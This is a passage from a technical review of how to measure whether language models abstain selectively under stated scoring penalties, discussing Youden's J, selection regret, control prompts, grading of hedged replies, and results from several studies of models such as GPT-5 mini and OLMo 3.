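They calculate two proportions from these answers. Error capture is the share of the wrong answers that the model withheld in the first stage. Correct-answer retention is the share of the right answers that it gave in the first stage. Their sum minus 1 is J, an index that W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. Here, abstaining corresponds to a positive test result, and a wrong answer corresponds to having the disease.

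J measures selectivity as the abstention rate on wrong answers minus the abstention rate on right answers. A J of 1 means that the model withheld every wrong answer and no right ones. If the model abstains on 60% of questions at random, it withholds about 60% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones, so J is about 0. A negative J means that the model withholds right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

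Either proportion alone would be misleading, because a model that never answers drops every wrong answer. The error rate among the answers given has the same weakness. When Zong and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it answered 0.2% of the questions. Its error rate on those was 12%, the lowest of any method they tried on that model, but its J was only 0.006.

In the earlier ten-question example, a model with calibrated credences follows the rule exactly. If it had to answer every question, it would get 6.28 right and 3.72 wrong on average. At a penalty of 3, it answers four and withholds six. The withheld answers contain 3.25 of the expected errors, so error capture is 3.25/3.72, or 0.87. The answers it gives contain 3.53 of the expected right answers, so retention is 3.53/6.28, or 0.56. J is therefore 0.44. The last column below treats the expected counts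 as actual ones and gives the J of a model that gave the same number of answers but knew for certain which of its answers were right.

| Penalty | Questions answered | Error capture | Correct-answer retention | J | J with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

J is lowest at a penalty of 9, although the model does exactly what it should at all three penalties. J is low there because the model keeps only two answers, and even if both were certain to be right, they would make up less than a third of the right answers available.

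The dependence on coverage is easier to see in a formula. If c is coverage, q is the accuracy of the answers given and a is the accuracy the model would have if it answered everything, then

J = c(q − a) / (a(1 − a)).

The bracketed term q − a is the improvement from answering selectively. J multiplies this improvement by coverage, so a model that answers very few questions gets a low J however well it chooses them.

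The stated penalty also has no effect on where J peaks. Withholding one more answer with credence p adds (1 − p)/3.72 to error capture and subtracts p/6.28 from retention. The gain exceeds the loss whenever p is below 0.628, the model's overall accuracy. J is therefore highest, at 0.47, when the model gives only the five answers with credences above 0.628. A model that maximized J would behave as though a mistake lost about 1.7 points, whatever penalty the prompt stated.

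A higher J under one prompt than another is thus hard to interpret if coverage has also changed. The model may have become better at choosing, or its coverage may only have moved closer to the peak. This problem affects some of Zong and colleagues' comparisons. When they removed parts of their prompt one at a time, GPT-5 mini's coverage ranged from 25% to 76%, yet they interpreted the differences in J as showing how well the model targeted its errors.

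Exam researchers have a partial remedy in d′, an index from signal detection theory that estimates how far apart right and wrong answers lie on a student's internal scale of confidence. Arnold and colleagues calculate it from the same two proportions, which they call the hit rate (correct-answer retention) and the false-alarm rate (the share of wrong answers that a student reports). In the ten-question example, d′ hardly changes, at 1.23, 1.30 and 1.32 for penalties of 1, 3 and 9, while J falls from 0.44 to 0.27. But the calculation assumes that confidence has a bell-shaped distribution of the same width for right and wrong answers, and it becomes unstable when a model gives only a handful of wrong answers.

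### Comparing choices at the same coverage

The more direct solution is to hold coverage fixed. Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions. An experimenter ranks all 1,000 candidate answers by a measure of confidence, such as P(True) or stated confidence, and picks the top 400. Both selections contain the same number of answers, so any difference in accuracy comes from which questions they include. J and the error rate can also be compared between the two selections.

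Zong and colleagues compare their prompt with stated confidence and token probability in this way. Moon uses a similar comparison, which he calls selection regret. If the model abstains on m questions, Moon finds the m answers with the lowest P(True), counts the right answers in each set, and divides the difference by m. A positive figure means the model withheld more right answers than it would have by abstaining on the answers with the lowest P(True).

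In the ten-question example, at a penalty of 3, the model that judges questions by how hard they look withholds its answer about the village, which has a high credence, and gives its answer about the film, which has a lower one. The six answers it withholds include 3.07 right ones on average, while the six with the lowest credences include 2.75. Its selection regret is therefore 0.32/6, or about 0.05, and its J is 0.30 when 0.44 was attainable. Coverage is four questions in both cases, so it would not have shown the difference.

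If a measure of confidence selects better than the model does, the model's decisions did not fully reflect information that was available in some form about which answers are right. If the two do equally well, the model may still not have used that measure, since different methods can be equally accurate. The comparison also can't show whether the model's coverage suits the penalty, because it gives the measure the same coverage. For example, a model that answers 400 questions at every penalty could have no selection regret.

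The timing of the confidence ratings also matters. In Zong and colleagues' protocol, the model rates a withheld answer when it is forced to guess, after it has said that it doesn't know. It might state low confidence partly to be consistent with that abstention. The ranking would then partly reproduce the abstention decisions it is meant to be an alternative to, and the comparison would understate what an independent rating could do. Moon avoids this by first telling the model never to abstain and then asking about the answer it gives.

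Another difficulty is that models often state the same confidence for a large share of their answers. If 300 answers are tied at 95% and the experimenter needs only 100 of them, the ranking does not determine which to take. Moon averages over the possible choices in a comparison of this kind. That is fair, but it makes selection partly random when a ranking has many ties.

### Isolating the newly dropped answers

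J at a given penalty covers every abstention, including those the model would have made anyway, so it can hide the effect of the penalty. Suppose the model in the example chooses its first three abstentions by credence at a penalty of 1, then drops three more answers at random when the penalty rises to 3. Its J at a penalty of 3 is still 0.24 on average, because the first three abstentions were well chosen. A reader might wrongly conclude that the higher penalty led the model to withhold its weaker answers.

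The remedy is to look only at the questions the model answered at the lower penalty. Of the seven answers in the example, 1.62 are wrong on average and 5.38 are right. When the penalty rises to 3, the model that follows the rule drops 71% of the wrong answers and 34% of the right ones, a difference of 0.37. A model that drops three answers at random loses 43% of each, so the difference is 0.

Newly dropped answers are also easier to collect, because the model already gave them at the lower penalty and the experimenter does not need to force it to answer. The experimenter can run the two checks described earlier, comparing the accuracy of these answers with the accuracy of the answers the model still gives and with the two break-even probabilities.

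The disadvantage is that there are often very few newly dropped answers. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions and its abstention rate rises by 5 percentage points between two penalties. If it doesn't start answering any questions it had skipped before, it drops 50 answers. When their true accuracy is p, the standard error of the observed accuracy is the square root of p(1 − p)/50, which is about 7 percentage points when p is near 50%. An observed accuracy of 62% would be compatible with true values from about 49% to 75%, which is practically the whole range that fixed, calibrated credences predict between penalties of 1 and 3.

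Comparing the dropped answers with the kept ones is only of limited help. If the model keeps 650 answers, we can estimate their accuracy to within a few points, but the difference between the two groups is at least as uncertain as the accuracy of the smaller group, the dropped answers. If the dropped answers are right 62% of the time and the kept ones 77%, an experiment of this size would fail to find a statistically significant difference about four times in ten.

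To narrow the margin of error to 5 points, the experimenter would need about 360 newly dropped answers. With the same 5-point rise in abstention, that takes about 7,200 questions, more than the 4,326 in SimpleQA. A wider gap between the penalties should produce more dropped answers, but it also widens the range of accuracies that the rule allows. If the higher penalty is 9, the range is 0.5 to 0.9 instead of 0.5 to 0.75.

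Very high abstention causes the same problem because it leaves few answers to compare. One of Moon's prompts made the released version of OLMo 3 7B abstain on 97% of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, which left about 15 answers. Moon compared the questions the model answered with the same number of questions selected using P(True). The estimated difference in accuracy was zero, with an interval from −43 to +33 percentage points. That interval is too wide to show whether the model chooses as well as P(True) does.

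### When the forced answer isn't the one withheld

All of these measures except the last assume that a forced answer shows what the model would have said. This seems reasonable for people, since only 1.1% of answers changed between the two halves of Koriat and Goldsmith's first experiment, and the researchers excluded those answers. Language models can be less stable, because telling them never to abstain changes the prompt.

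The two-stage protocol also gives the model a second attempt at the questions it skipped. Arnold and colleagues raise this objection to exam studies in which students go back to their blanks, because the omitted questions get more thought than the others. In a preliminary test with GPT-4o mini, Zong and colleagues asked for the best guess in the same reply as the abstention, so the model wrote its guess directly after "I don't know", which might have affected the guess. The prompt also told the model in advance that it would get to guess, which could have made it more likely to abstain.

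In *No Special K!*, Higham (2007) had students answer SAT questions with a penalty of either 0.25 or 4 points for each error. In one experiment, the students gave their best guesses for the questions they had left unanswered. In another, as Arnold and colleagues recount, students answered every question once and labelled each answer "go for points" or "guess", and only the "go for points" answers counted towards the score. The two procedures gave very similar results.

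An experimenter could do the same with a model by asking it to answer every question and label each answer as submitted or withheld. Every answer would then come from the same prompt. But the model would be deciding whether to submit an answer it had already written, whereas an ordinary penalty prompt lets it decline without writing one. The close agreement among students does not show whether models decide the same way in both situations, so that would need to be tested.

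Order can matter too, at least for people. In Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment, students who first had to answer every question later used an average threshold of 0.75, while those who could skip questions from the start used 0.56. Separate conversations prevent this carry-over in a model.

Two simple checks can detect answers that change between prompts. The first is to compare the accuracy of all the candidate answers, forced and free together, under each prompt. Zong and colleagues found that this accuracy changed only modestly between their prompts, which suggests that most of the improvement came from better choices about which questions to answer. Changes from right to wrong could still have cancelled out changes from wrong to right. The second check is to compare the answers one by one wherever the model gave one under both prompts.

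Moon's results show how much this can matter. Averaged over twelve versions of small models, the selection regret relative to P(True) was 0.068. It fell to 0.013 in a planned check that used only unchanged answers, and rose to 0.148 in another that graded whatever answer each reply contained. Neither check is clearly the right correction. Answers that change between prompts are probably less reliable, so leaving them out removes many cases where abstaining would have been sensible.

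Telling a model to answer every question doesn't always produce an answer. When Moon prepared training data from 3,000 trivia questions, OLMo 3 7B was told never to abstain, but it still abstained on 28 questions and hit the length limit on another 432. Counting these replies as wrong answers would inflate error capture if the model also abstained on those questions when it was free to. Moon excluded them, which is safer, but the results then apply only to questions the model can be made to answer.

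### Hedged replies and repeated prompts

Graders first have to decide what counts as an abstention. "I don't know" clearly does, but a hedge such as "Records from the period are unclear, but it may have been 2002" could be graded as a wrong answer or an abstention. If a higher penalty makes a model hedge more but not decline more, a grader who counts hedges as abstentions will find that coverage has fallen, while one who counts them as answers will find no change.

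Moon compared two ways of deciding whether a reply was an abstention. The main grader, another language model, judged the content of the whole reply. The alternative was a fixed rule that checked the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure" or "I abstain". Under the standard wording of the scoring rule, 12.7% of replies were abstentions with such a phrase in the first sentence, and only the main grader counted another 7.7% as abstentions. For three of the four model families, nearly all the abstentions had no such phrase in the first sentence.

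The choice of grader affected the conclusions. The fixed rule found so few abstentions that selection regret could be calculated for only four of the twelve versions. For those four, switching from the main grader to the rule raised the average regret relative to P(True) from 0.097 to 0.296, partly because the rule used a different standard for right answers.

Human labels can help settle which grader to trust. On a random sample of 240 replies, Moon's main grader agreed with the final human-checked labels 97% of the time, while the fixed rule agreed 84% of the time. That is good evidence for the main grader on ordinary replies. But even a 3% error rate would affect 30 replies in 1,000, which is a lot when the analysis rests on 50 newly dropped answers, so it would make sense to have people check all 50. Requiring the model to reply with either an answer or a fixed phrase would remove the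 ambiguity, but doing so can greatly increase abstention by itself.

Graders can also mark wrong answers as right. In their preliminary test, Zong and colleagues accepted any answer that contained a listed answer or was contained in one. By that standard, "John" would be right if the listed answer were "John Adams". If forced guesses tend to be shorter than free answers, such a rule could make withheld answers look more accurate than they were.

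Finally, some questions will move between answered and unanswered even when the penalty stays the same. We can only find out how many by running the same prompt again. Suppose we repeat the prompt with a penalty of 1, and 30 of 1,000 questions go from answered to unanswered while another 30 go the other way. When we then raise the penalty to 3, the model drops 80 answers and gives 30 new ones. Abstention has risen by 5 percentage points, as before, but about 30 of the 80 dropped answers would probably have been dropped without the higher penalty.

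Those 30 answers dilute the result. If they are right 77% of the time and the 50 that the penalty removed are right 62% of the time, the observed accuracy of all 80 is about 68%. If noise affects similar questions at both penalties, the experimenter can estimate the accuracy of the 50 by taking the number of right answers among the 80, subtracting the number of right answers that disappeared in the repeat run, and dividing by 50. This correction raises the standard error from 7 points to about 10, so the experiment needs roughly twice as many questions for the same precision.

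Repeating the same prompt reveals no noise if the model always picks the most probable next token. The experimenter then needs to change the prompt trivially, such as by adding a line break or reordering a sentence, while keeping the penalty and the offer to abstain the same. Several such variations are better than one, because a single change in layout might make the model more or less willing to answer overall.

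## Which control prompts separate the penalty from the wording around it?

Prompts that state a penalty usually differ from ordinary prompts in several ways at once. An experimenter might add this to a plain question: "Mistakes are costly here, so be careful. A right answer earns 1 point, 'I don't know' earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 9. Reply with only your answer or 'I don't know'." If the model then abstains more, the reason may be the 9-point penalty, but it may also be the warning, the offer to abstain, the restriction on the form of the reply or the added length of more than 30 words.

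A control prompt keeps some of these features and removes or changes the others. Each of the following isolates something different.

| Control prompt | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The warning and the offer to abstain, with no points | Whether a stern tone raises abstention when no penalty is stated | A model that uses its credences might take the warning to mean that mistakes cost a lot, and raise its bar accordingly |
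| The offer to abstain, with no warning or points | Whether the model only needed to learn that it may abstain | "If you don't know" sets a bar of its own, and the model has to guess how high it is |
| The reply format, with no offer to abstain | Whether short replies change the count, for example by removing hedges | Whether the format has a different effect once abstaining is one of the permitted replies |
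| An unrelated instruction of similar length | Whether any extra text changes how often the model answers | Which part of the penalty prompt matters, if the unrelated text does nothing |
| The full scoring rule with a penalty of 0 | Whether talk of points raises abstention when a wrong answer costs nothing | Whether the model declines to state things it doubts, whatever the score |
| The same words with another number | Whether the size of the penalty matters | Whether the model compares the number with a credence or treats a bigger number as a louder warning |

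The zero-penalty prompt gives the clearest prediction, because a model that follows the scoring rule should answer every question if abstaining also earns nothing. Deleting the scoring rule is a weaker control because it also removes the words "wrong" and "loses". Moon's prompt for a threshold of 0 isn't neutral either, since it tells the model never to abstain. Zong and colleagues compared penalties of 0 and 1, but in prompts that also rewarded abstention. With a reward of 0.4, the break-even probabilities are 0.4 and 0.7. For every reward they tried, GPT-5 mini abstained more at a penalty of 1 than at 0, as the rule requires, but a reaction to the mere mention of a loss would produce the same result.

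Multiplying every score by ten leaves the break-even probability unchanged, so it tests whether a model reacts to the size of the printed penalty. Zong and colleagues found that rescaling all the scores made almost no difference, as the rule predicts. But a model that ignored the numbers would also pass, so the test is informative only for models that respond when the break-even probability changes.

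### Extra text can have effects of its own

*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a study of a small language model trained only on French, shows why a control for length is useful. Putting a list of French–English word equivalents before English test questions appeared to raise scores by 5 to 9 percentage points, but the comparison had also changed the answer template. With the template held fixed, the relevant list raised scores by 2.3 points and a list of unrelated statements raised them by 2.6. The vocabulary had contributed nothing, and much of the original gain came from the answer template.

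A neutral control needs more than a matching word count. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines whether models abandon right answers under pressure, uses a filler sentence that contains no instruction. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a generic reminder of roughly equal length, such as one to format the reply properly. A generic instruction is the closer match for a scoring rule, which also tells the model to do something. But one version of that reminder tells the model to read the scenario carefully, and in a penalty experiment the word "carefully" could itself be a cue for caution.

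The position of an instruction can also matter. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, one small model gave in to the challenge 19 points more often, and another 8 points less often, when the instruction to reply with only a letter was moved from the challenge to the original question. These figures are rough because there were only 36 questions, but they are a reason to put a control sentence exactly where the penalty sentence was.

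### Permission to abstain

The offer to abstain can have a large effect by itself. Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions when the prompt only asked for an answer, and 29% when it also invited the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answer rate fell from almost 100% to 70%.

GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions under the full prompt, which deducts 1 point for a mistake and gives 0.4 for abstaining. The scoring rule appears to lower coverage by 41 percentage points when this result is compared with the plain prompt, but to raise it by 27 points when compared with the permission prompt. Neither comparison isolates the scoring rule, because the full prompt also includes a set of principles and asks the model to state its confidence. Removing only the request for confidence reduced coverage from 56% to 25%.

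A cleaner comparison includes the option to abstain in both prompts. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) let eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer "I don't know" whether or not the prompt stated a penalty. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o abstained 4.9% of the time with no scoring rule and 20.8% of the time with a 100-point penalty for mistakes. The option to abstain cannot explain this rise of about 16 percentage points, because it was in both prompts. The scoring rule could explain it, but so could the alarming look of "-100 points" or the accompanying instruction to maximize the expected reward.

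Offering the option to abstain does not always have an effect. Mohamadi and colleagues listed "I don't know" as a fifth option on 1,273 medical exam questions, and none of the eleven models ever chose it, with or without a penalty. An experimenter therefore needs to run the permission control on the same models and questions as the penalty prompt, rather than rely on the effect measured in another study.

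### Moon's test of reply format against threshold

Moon varied the reply format and the threshold independently. Twelve versions of small open models, taken from three training stages each of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, received the same 500 short factual questions. The prompts contained either no rule or the *Nature* paper's instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being correct is below a threshold. Half of the prompts also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

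| Mean abstention | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With no rule to follow, it raised abstention from 4% to 54%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval, 0.4 to 1.2). Individual versions ranged from a 5.8-point decrease to a 2.4-point increase.

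With the line in place, adding the rule raised abstention by another 37 to 39 points, whichever threshold it stated. The cause might be the instruction to abstain, the mention of probability or the statement of how abstentions score. A similar sentence with no threshold, such as "Abstain unless you are sure", would help identify the cause, but Moon did not test one with the line.

Abstention with the line had almost no room to rise, because the models were already declining 93% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5. Moon points out that abstention didn't rise without the line either, where there was plenty of room. It fell by 5.5 points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Moon also tested other open models. In four of them, abstention with the line stayed between 38% and 66%, and raising the threshold increased it by at most 3.4 points.

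The results for the four other models are better evidence against the objection, because their prompts explicitly offered abstention and they had room to abstain more often. Without that offer, a model might not have treated abstaining as a normal reply. However, these four models were an exploratory addition to the study, and their small increases in abstention don't rule out a weak response to the threshold.

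Flat abstention can also be correct if nearly all of a model's credences are below the lowest threshold. With the line, the released version of OLMo 3 7B declined almost every question at a threshold of 0.5, and its forced answers to those questions were right only 32% of the time. But if the models had used the available information better, they would have abstained much more often at 0.9 than at 0.5. When Moon recalibrated P(True) using the correct answers, the recalibrated value exceeded 0.5 for 46% of the questions on average across the twelve versions, and 0.9 for only 4%. The models' behaviour therefore fits the rule only if their credences were much lower than this measure suggests they should have been.

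### The same threshold in other words

Moon also tried several other prompts on the same 500 questions. All but the permission line state a threshold of 0.75 or its equivalent in points.

| Prompt | Mean abstention |
|---|---|
| Standard rule | 20% |
| Rule in points, with a loss of 3 for a mistake | 24% |
| Reply "I don't know" if the probability is below 75%, with the scores spelled out | 35% |
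| Answer only if more than 75% sure, and otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Standard rule, after a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Standard rule with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The permission line asks the model to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer, and states no threshold. It led to more than twice as much abstention as the standard rule did at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9.

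The request for brevity comes closest to testing the reply format alone. It lowered abstention from 20% to 9%, while the "I abstain" line raised it to 91%. Moon takes this contrast and the effect of the permission line as a sign that naming the abstention matters more than restricting the reply. That seems likely, but Moon acknowledges that the "I abstain" line does both and that the experiment can't separate their effects. The request for brevity is also less restrictive, since it allows any short reply, while the "I abstain" line allows only two kinds. Short replies also leave less room for the hedges that Moon's main grader often counted as abstentions, so part of the fall to 9% may be a change of style. Adding "Reply with only your answer" to the same rule would be a closer control.

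A single model can be more erratic than averages show. The released version of OLMo 3 7B answered 2% of the questions when told to reply "I don't know" below 75% confidence, and 93% when told to answer only if more than 75% sure. These figures come from the fixed rule that looks for abstentions in the first sentence, but no plausible grading error explains a gap that wide. Yet when Moon kept the wording of a points rule the same and raised the penalty from 1 to 3 to 4, the model's coverage rose slightly, from 40% to 42% to 46%, although a higher penalty should have lowered it.

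A model that ignores the stated number under one wording may respond to it under another. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, given a prompt written for GPT-4o, abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%. They used the paraphrase with the most abstention at 100% for their main experiment, where abstention rose with the threshold.

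Choosing a prompt this way is reasonable for studying a model that can respond, but the result describes the model under a favourable wording. A paraphrase could also score highly at the 100% threshold by making the model abstain at every threshold. Testing the full range of thresholds guards against this. Moon used only two formats when varying the threshold across all the models, so the flat results might not hold for every phrasing.

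Wang and colleagues added a sentence telling models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain, so as to avoid the penalty, but the models' decisions hardly changed. The added sentence also repeated the offer to abstain and warned about the penalty, so a caution cue doesn't automatically raise abstention in every model.

### An extra option on true/false questions

Abstention can rise without any instruction about uncertainty. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025; the 2026 revision covers newer models) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 500 logic problems from each of two datasets. Each problem had a definite answer: given some premises, a conclusion was either true or false. The researchers then added "Unknown" as a third option.

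Accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. The largest effect was on GPT-5.4-nano, whose accuracy on one dataset fell from 62% to 23%. Relabelling the options as A, B and C made little difference, so the true/false labels were not the cause.

Next, Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often, and abstention rates stayed within 6.2 points of the original. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Evidently the models did not need the word "Unknown" to abstain, because they treated a meaningless third option as a way of declining to choose.

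To see whether the models could have answered the questions they abstained on, Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and asked those questions again. The forced answers were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the abstentions reflected a bias rather than an inability to answer.

The models could clearly do better than guess, but they may still have been uncertain. Their overall accuracy was about 79% before the extra option appeared, so the problems they abandoned were harder than average. If a model held a calibrated credence of 0.66 in each of those answers, abstaining would be correct at a penalty of 3 and a mistake at a penalty of 1, but these prompts stated no penalty. The experiment does show that adding an option can remove many right answers, and that a researcher who added the option and the penalty together could easily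 mistake the option's effect for the penalty's.

The same change barely affected multiple-choice questions. Across four sets of four-option questions, the models chose "Unknown" between 0.2% and 7.4% of the time, and accuracy changed by at most 4.2 points. Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast with true/false questions. GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" for 22% of a true/false set on which it got 84% right, but for only 6% of a multiple-choice set on which it got 51% right.

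A likelier explanation is that "Unknown" can also mean, in a logic problem, that the premises neither prove nor refute the conclusion. The datasets include such conclusions, although the researchers left them out of this test. The models may therefore have chosen "Unknown" as a mistaken verdict on the premises rather than to express doubt. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, they answered in at least 94.6% of cases that the problem itself was unanswerable, and hardly ever that they were unable to solve it. The multiple-choice results may be the better guide for factual questions, which have an answer even when the model can't give it.

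### When every listed option is wrong

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, compared the effect of the penalty with that of the instruction about abstaining. They took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options and deleted the correct option from each. The models could choose one of the remaining options or reply "ABSTAIN". Under the stated rule, a correct answer earned 4 points, abstaining earned none and a mistake lost 0.5, 1 or 2.

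At a penalty of 1, the researchers compared three instructions: give the reply with the highest expected score, with abstention allowed; abstain if unsure; and abstain if none of the choices is correct. They used the last one when they varied the penalty. The percentages below show how often each model chose a wrong option on questions it had consistently answered correctly before the deletion.

| Model | "None correct" instruction, penalties of 0.5 / 1 / 2 | "Expected score" instruction, penalty of 1 | "If unsure" instruction, penalty of 1 |
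|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 13.1 / 12.8 / 13.2 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 15.2 / 15.5 / 14.8 | 23.4 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27.8 / 27.6 / 26.6 | 41.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 46.8 / 45.5 / 46.4 | 75.7 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2 / 9.1 / 9.9 | 31.2 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.5 / 13.6 / 12.1 | 21.7 | 22.8 |

Changing the penalty moved these rates by at most 1.5 points. Switching from the "expected score" instruction to the "none correct" instruction lowered them by 8 to 30 points.

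Both accounts predict the flat rates, so the rates do not show that the models ignored the penalty. Since a correct answer earns 4 points, the three break-even probabilities are only 0.11, 0.20 and 0.33. A model that notices that every option is wrong has a credence near 0 in each and should abstain at all three penalties. If it makes an error and is 90% sure of one option, it should choose that option at all three. The size of the penalty matters only for credences between 0.11 and 0.33, and a model that can solve the problem will seldom have a credence in that range.

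The "none correct" instruction is also more than a caution cue. A model given this instruction learns that the right answer may be missing, which could reasonably lower its credence in every remaining option. The "if unsure" instruction is closer to a simple call for caution. Compared with the "expected score" instruction, it reduced wrong choices in three models and increased them in the other three.

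### Caution without a penalty

No study of stated penalties appears to have included a placebo prompt, one that keeps the warning and the offer to abstain but omits the points and threshold. Moon's permission line has no warning, and Kim and Jung gave the scoring rule with every instruction. This is a serious omission, because such a prompt would test most directly whether the warning, rather than the penalty, makes models abstain.

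The closest evidence comes from Zong and colleagues, who removed the scoring rule from their full prompt but kept its request for confidence and its five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. GPT-5 mini's coverage rose from 56% to 76%, so the scoring rule had made the model abstain more than the rest of the prompt did alone. When they instead removed the principles and kept the scoring rule, coverage rose from 56% to 68%, so moral language with no number attached had lowered coverage by 12 points.

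These comparisons don't show the effect of the principles alone, because measuring that requires the coverage of a prompt with neither the principles nor the scoring rule. Zong and colleagues ran such a prompt, but their main comparison doesn't show its own coverage because they used its confidence ratings to select as many answers as the full prompt gave. The principles also differ from a penalty prompt in that they give general advice about honesty, whereas a penalty prompt warns that mistakes will be penalized.

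Some evidence from outside penalty research indicates that an instruction with no number can make a model abstain indiscriminately. *Dr. No* (2026) tested models on questions about images, some of which had no valid answer. On one benchmark, an instruction to abstain helped the models decline the unanswerable questions, but their accuracy on the answerable ones collapsed. On another, the instruction improved overall performance, but *Dr. No* attributes the gain to a broad shift towards caution.

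A placebo caution prompt would be easy to add to a penalty experiment, but equal abstention under the placebo and the penalty would be ambiguous, since a sensible model might take "mistakes are costly" to imply a penalty of about 9. A stronger test would pair stern wording with a low penalty and calm wording with a high one. One prompt could say that mistakes are extremely serious and state a penalty of 1, while the other used calm wording and stated a penalty of 9. Both would have the same abstention option, length and format. In the earlier ten-question example, a model that followed the rule would answer seven questions under the stern prompt and two under the calm one. A model that reacted only to the tone would answer fewer questions under the stern prompt than under the calm one.

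## Do models respond to the size of the penalty?

When two prompts differ only in the number of points a mistake loses, they contain the same warning, the same offer to abstain and the same format instructions, so none of these can explain why a model abstains more under one prompt than the other. Only the break-even probability changes, so a model that reacts merely to being warned should abstain equally often under both.

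A model that abstains equally often under two different penalties can still be responding correctly if none of its credences lie between the two break-even probabilities. Two research groups have tested payoffs that remove this ambiguity by making abstaining at least as good as answering, whatever the model's credences are.

The newest models tested were the four leading models of late 2025, in the case study by Kalai and colleagues. They did abstain more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores. At a threshold of 0.9, where a wrong answer loses 9 points, Claude Opus 4.5's score implies that it answered at least 11% of all the questions incorrectly, and Gemini 3 Pro's implies at least 17%.

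Their successors may behave differently. Small open models did worse. Moon gave four of them the same rule on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and none abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75.

### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

The instruction in the *Nature* study states the probability the model should use as its threshold. Wang and colleagues gave only the points, so the model had to work out the threshold. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and two models that reason at length before answering, and varied only the penalty in the prompt. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions; GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

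Abstention stayed nearly flat on all three benchmarks as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. This means little on GSM8K, because most of the models were almost certain of their answers and usually right. The result is more informative on the harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 68% at penalties of 10 or more, where the break-even probability is at least 91%. It answered almost every question although its stated confidence almost never justified answering, so its decisions agreed with its stated confidence on only 0.5% of the questions.

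For other models, overconfidence explains part of the result. Qwen3 Next, one of the reasoning models, stated an average confidence of 94% on HLE at the same penalties, so many of its answers had a stated confidence high enough to justify answering at a penalty of 10. Its accuracy was far lower than its stated confidence, but answering would still have been the right choice if those figures reflected its actual credences. The evidence that models don't use the penalty therefore comes mainly from models such as GPT-5 nano that answered despite expressing doubt.

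Stated confidence barely changed with the penalty, so higher stakes probably hadn't made the models surer of their answers.

Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence reached the break-even probability and counting it as an abstention otherwise. The table gives results for five of the ten models at penalties of 10 or more. Each score is divided by 1 plus the penalty so that large penalties don't dominate the average.

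| Model | HLE, model decides | HLE, rule applied from outside | GPQA, model decides | GPQA, rule applied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3 Next (reasoning) | −0.790 | −0.369 | −0.262 | −0.030 |

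All ten models scored higher on both benchmarks with the rule applied from outside. But even with the rule, all ten still scored below 0 on HLE, and only three scored above 0 on GPQA Diamond. A model that never answers scores 0, so most of the gain at these penalties came from answering less, and it doesn't show that stated confidence was good at picking out the right answers.

On GSM8K, applying the rule slightly lowered GPT-5 nano's average score. The model stated about 81% confidence but was right much more often, so the rule discarded correct answers. It may have decided whether to answer using a better estimate than the one it stated, a possibility that Wang and colleagues allow in general. But a model that answers every question would also do well when the questions are easy.

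The prompt may have contributed to the flat results. It instructs the model to "provide your best answer" and state its confidence, and mentions abstaining only in the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models to use that confidence to decide whether to answer, but this made hardly any difference.

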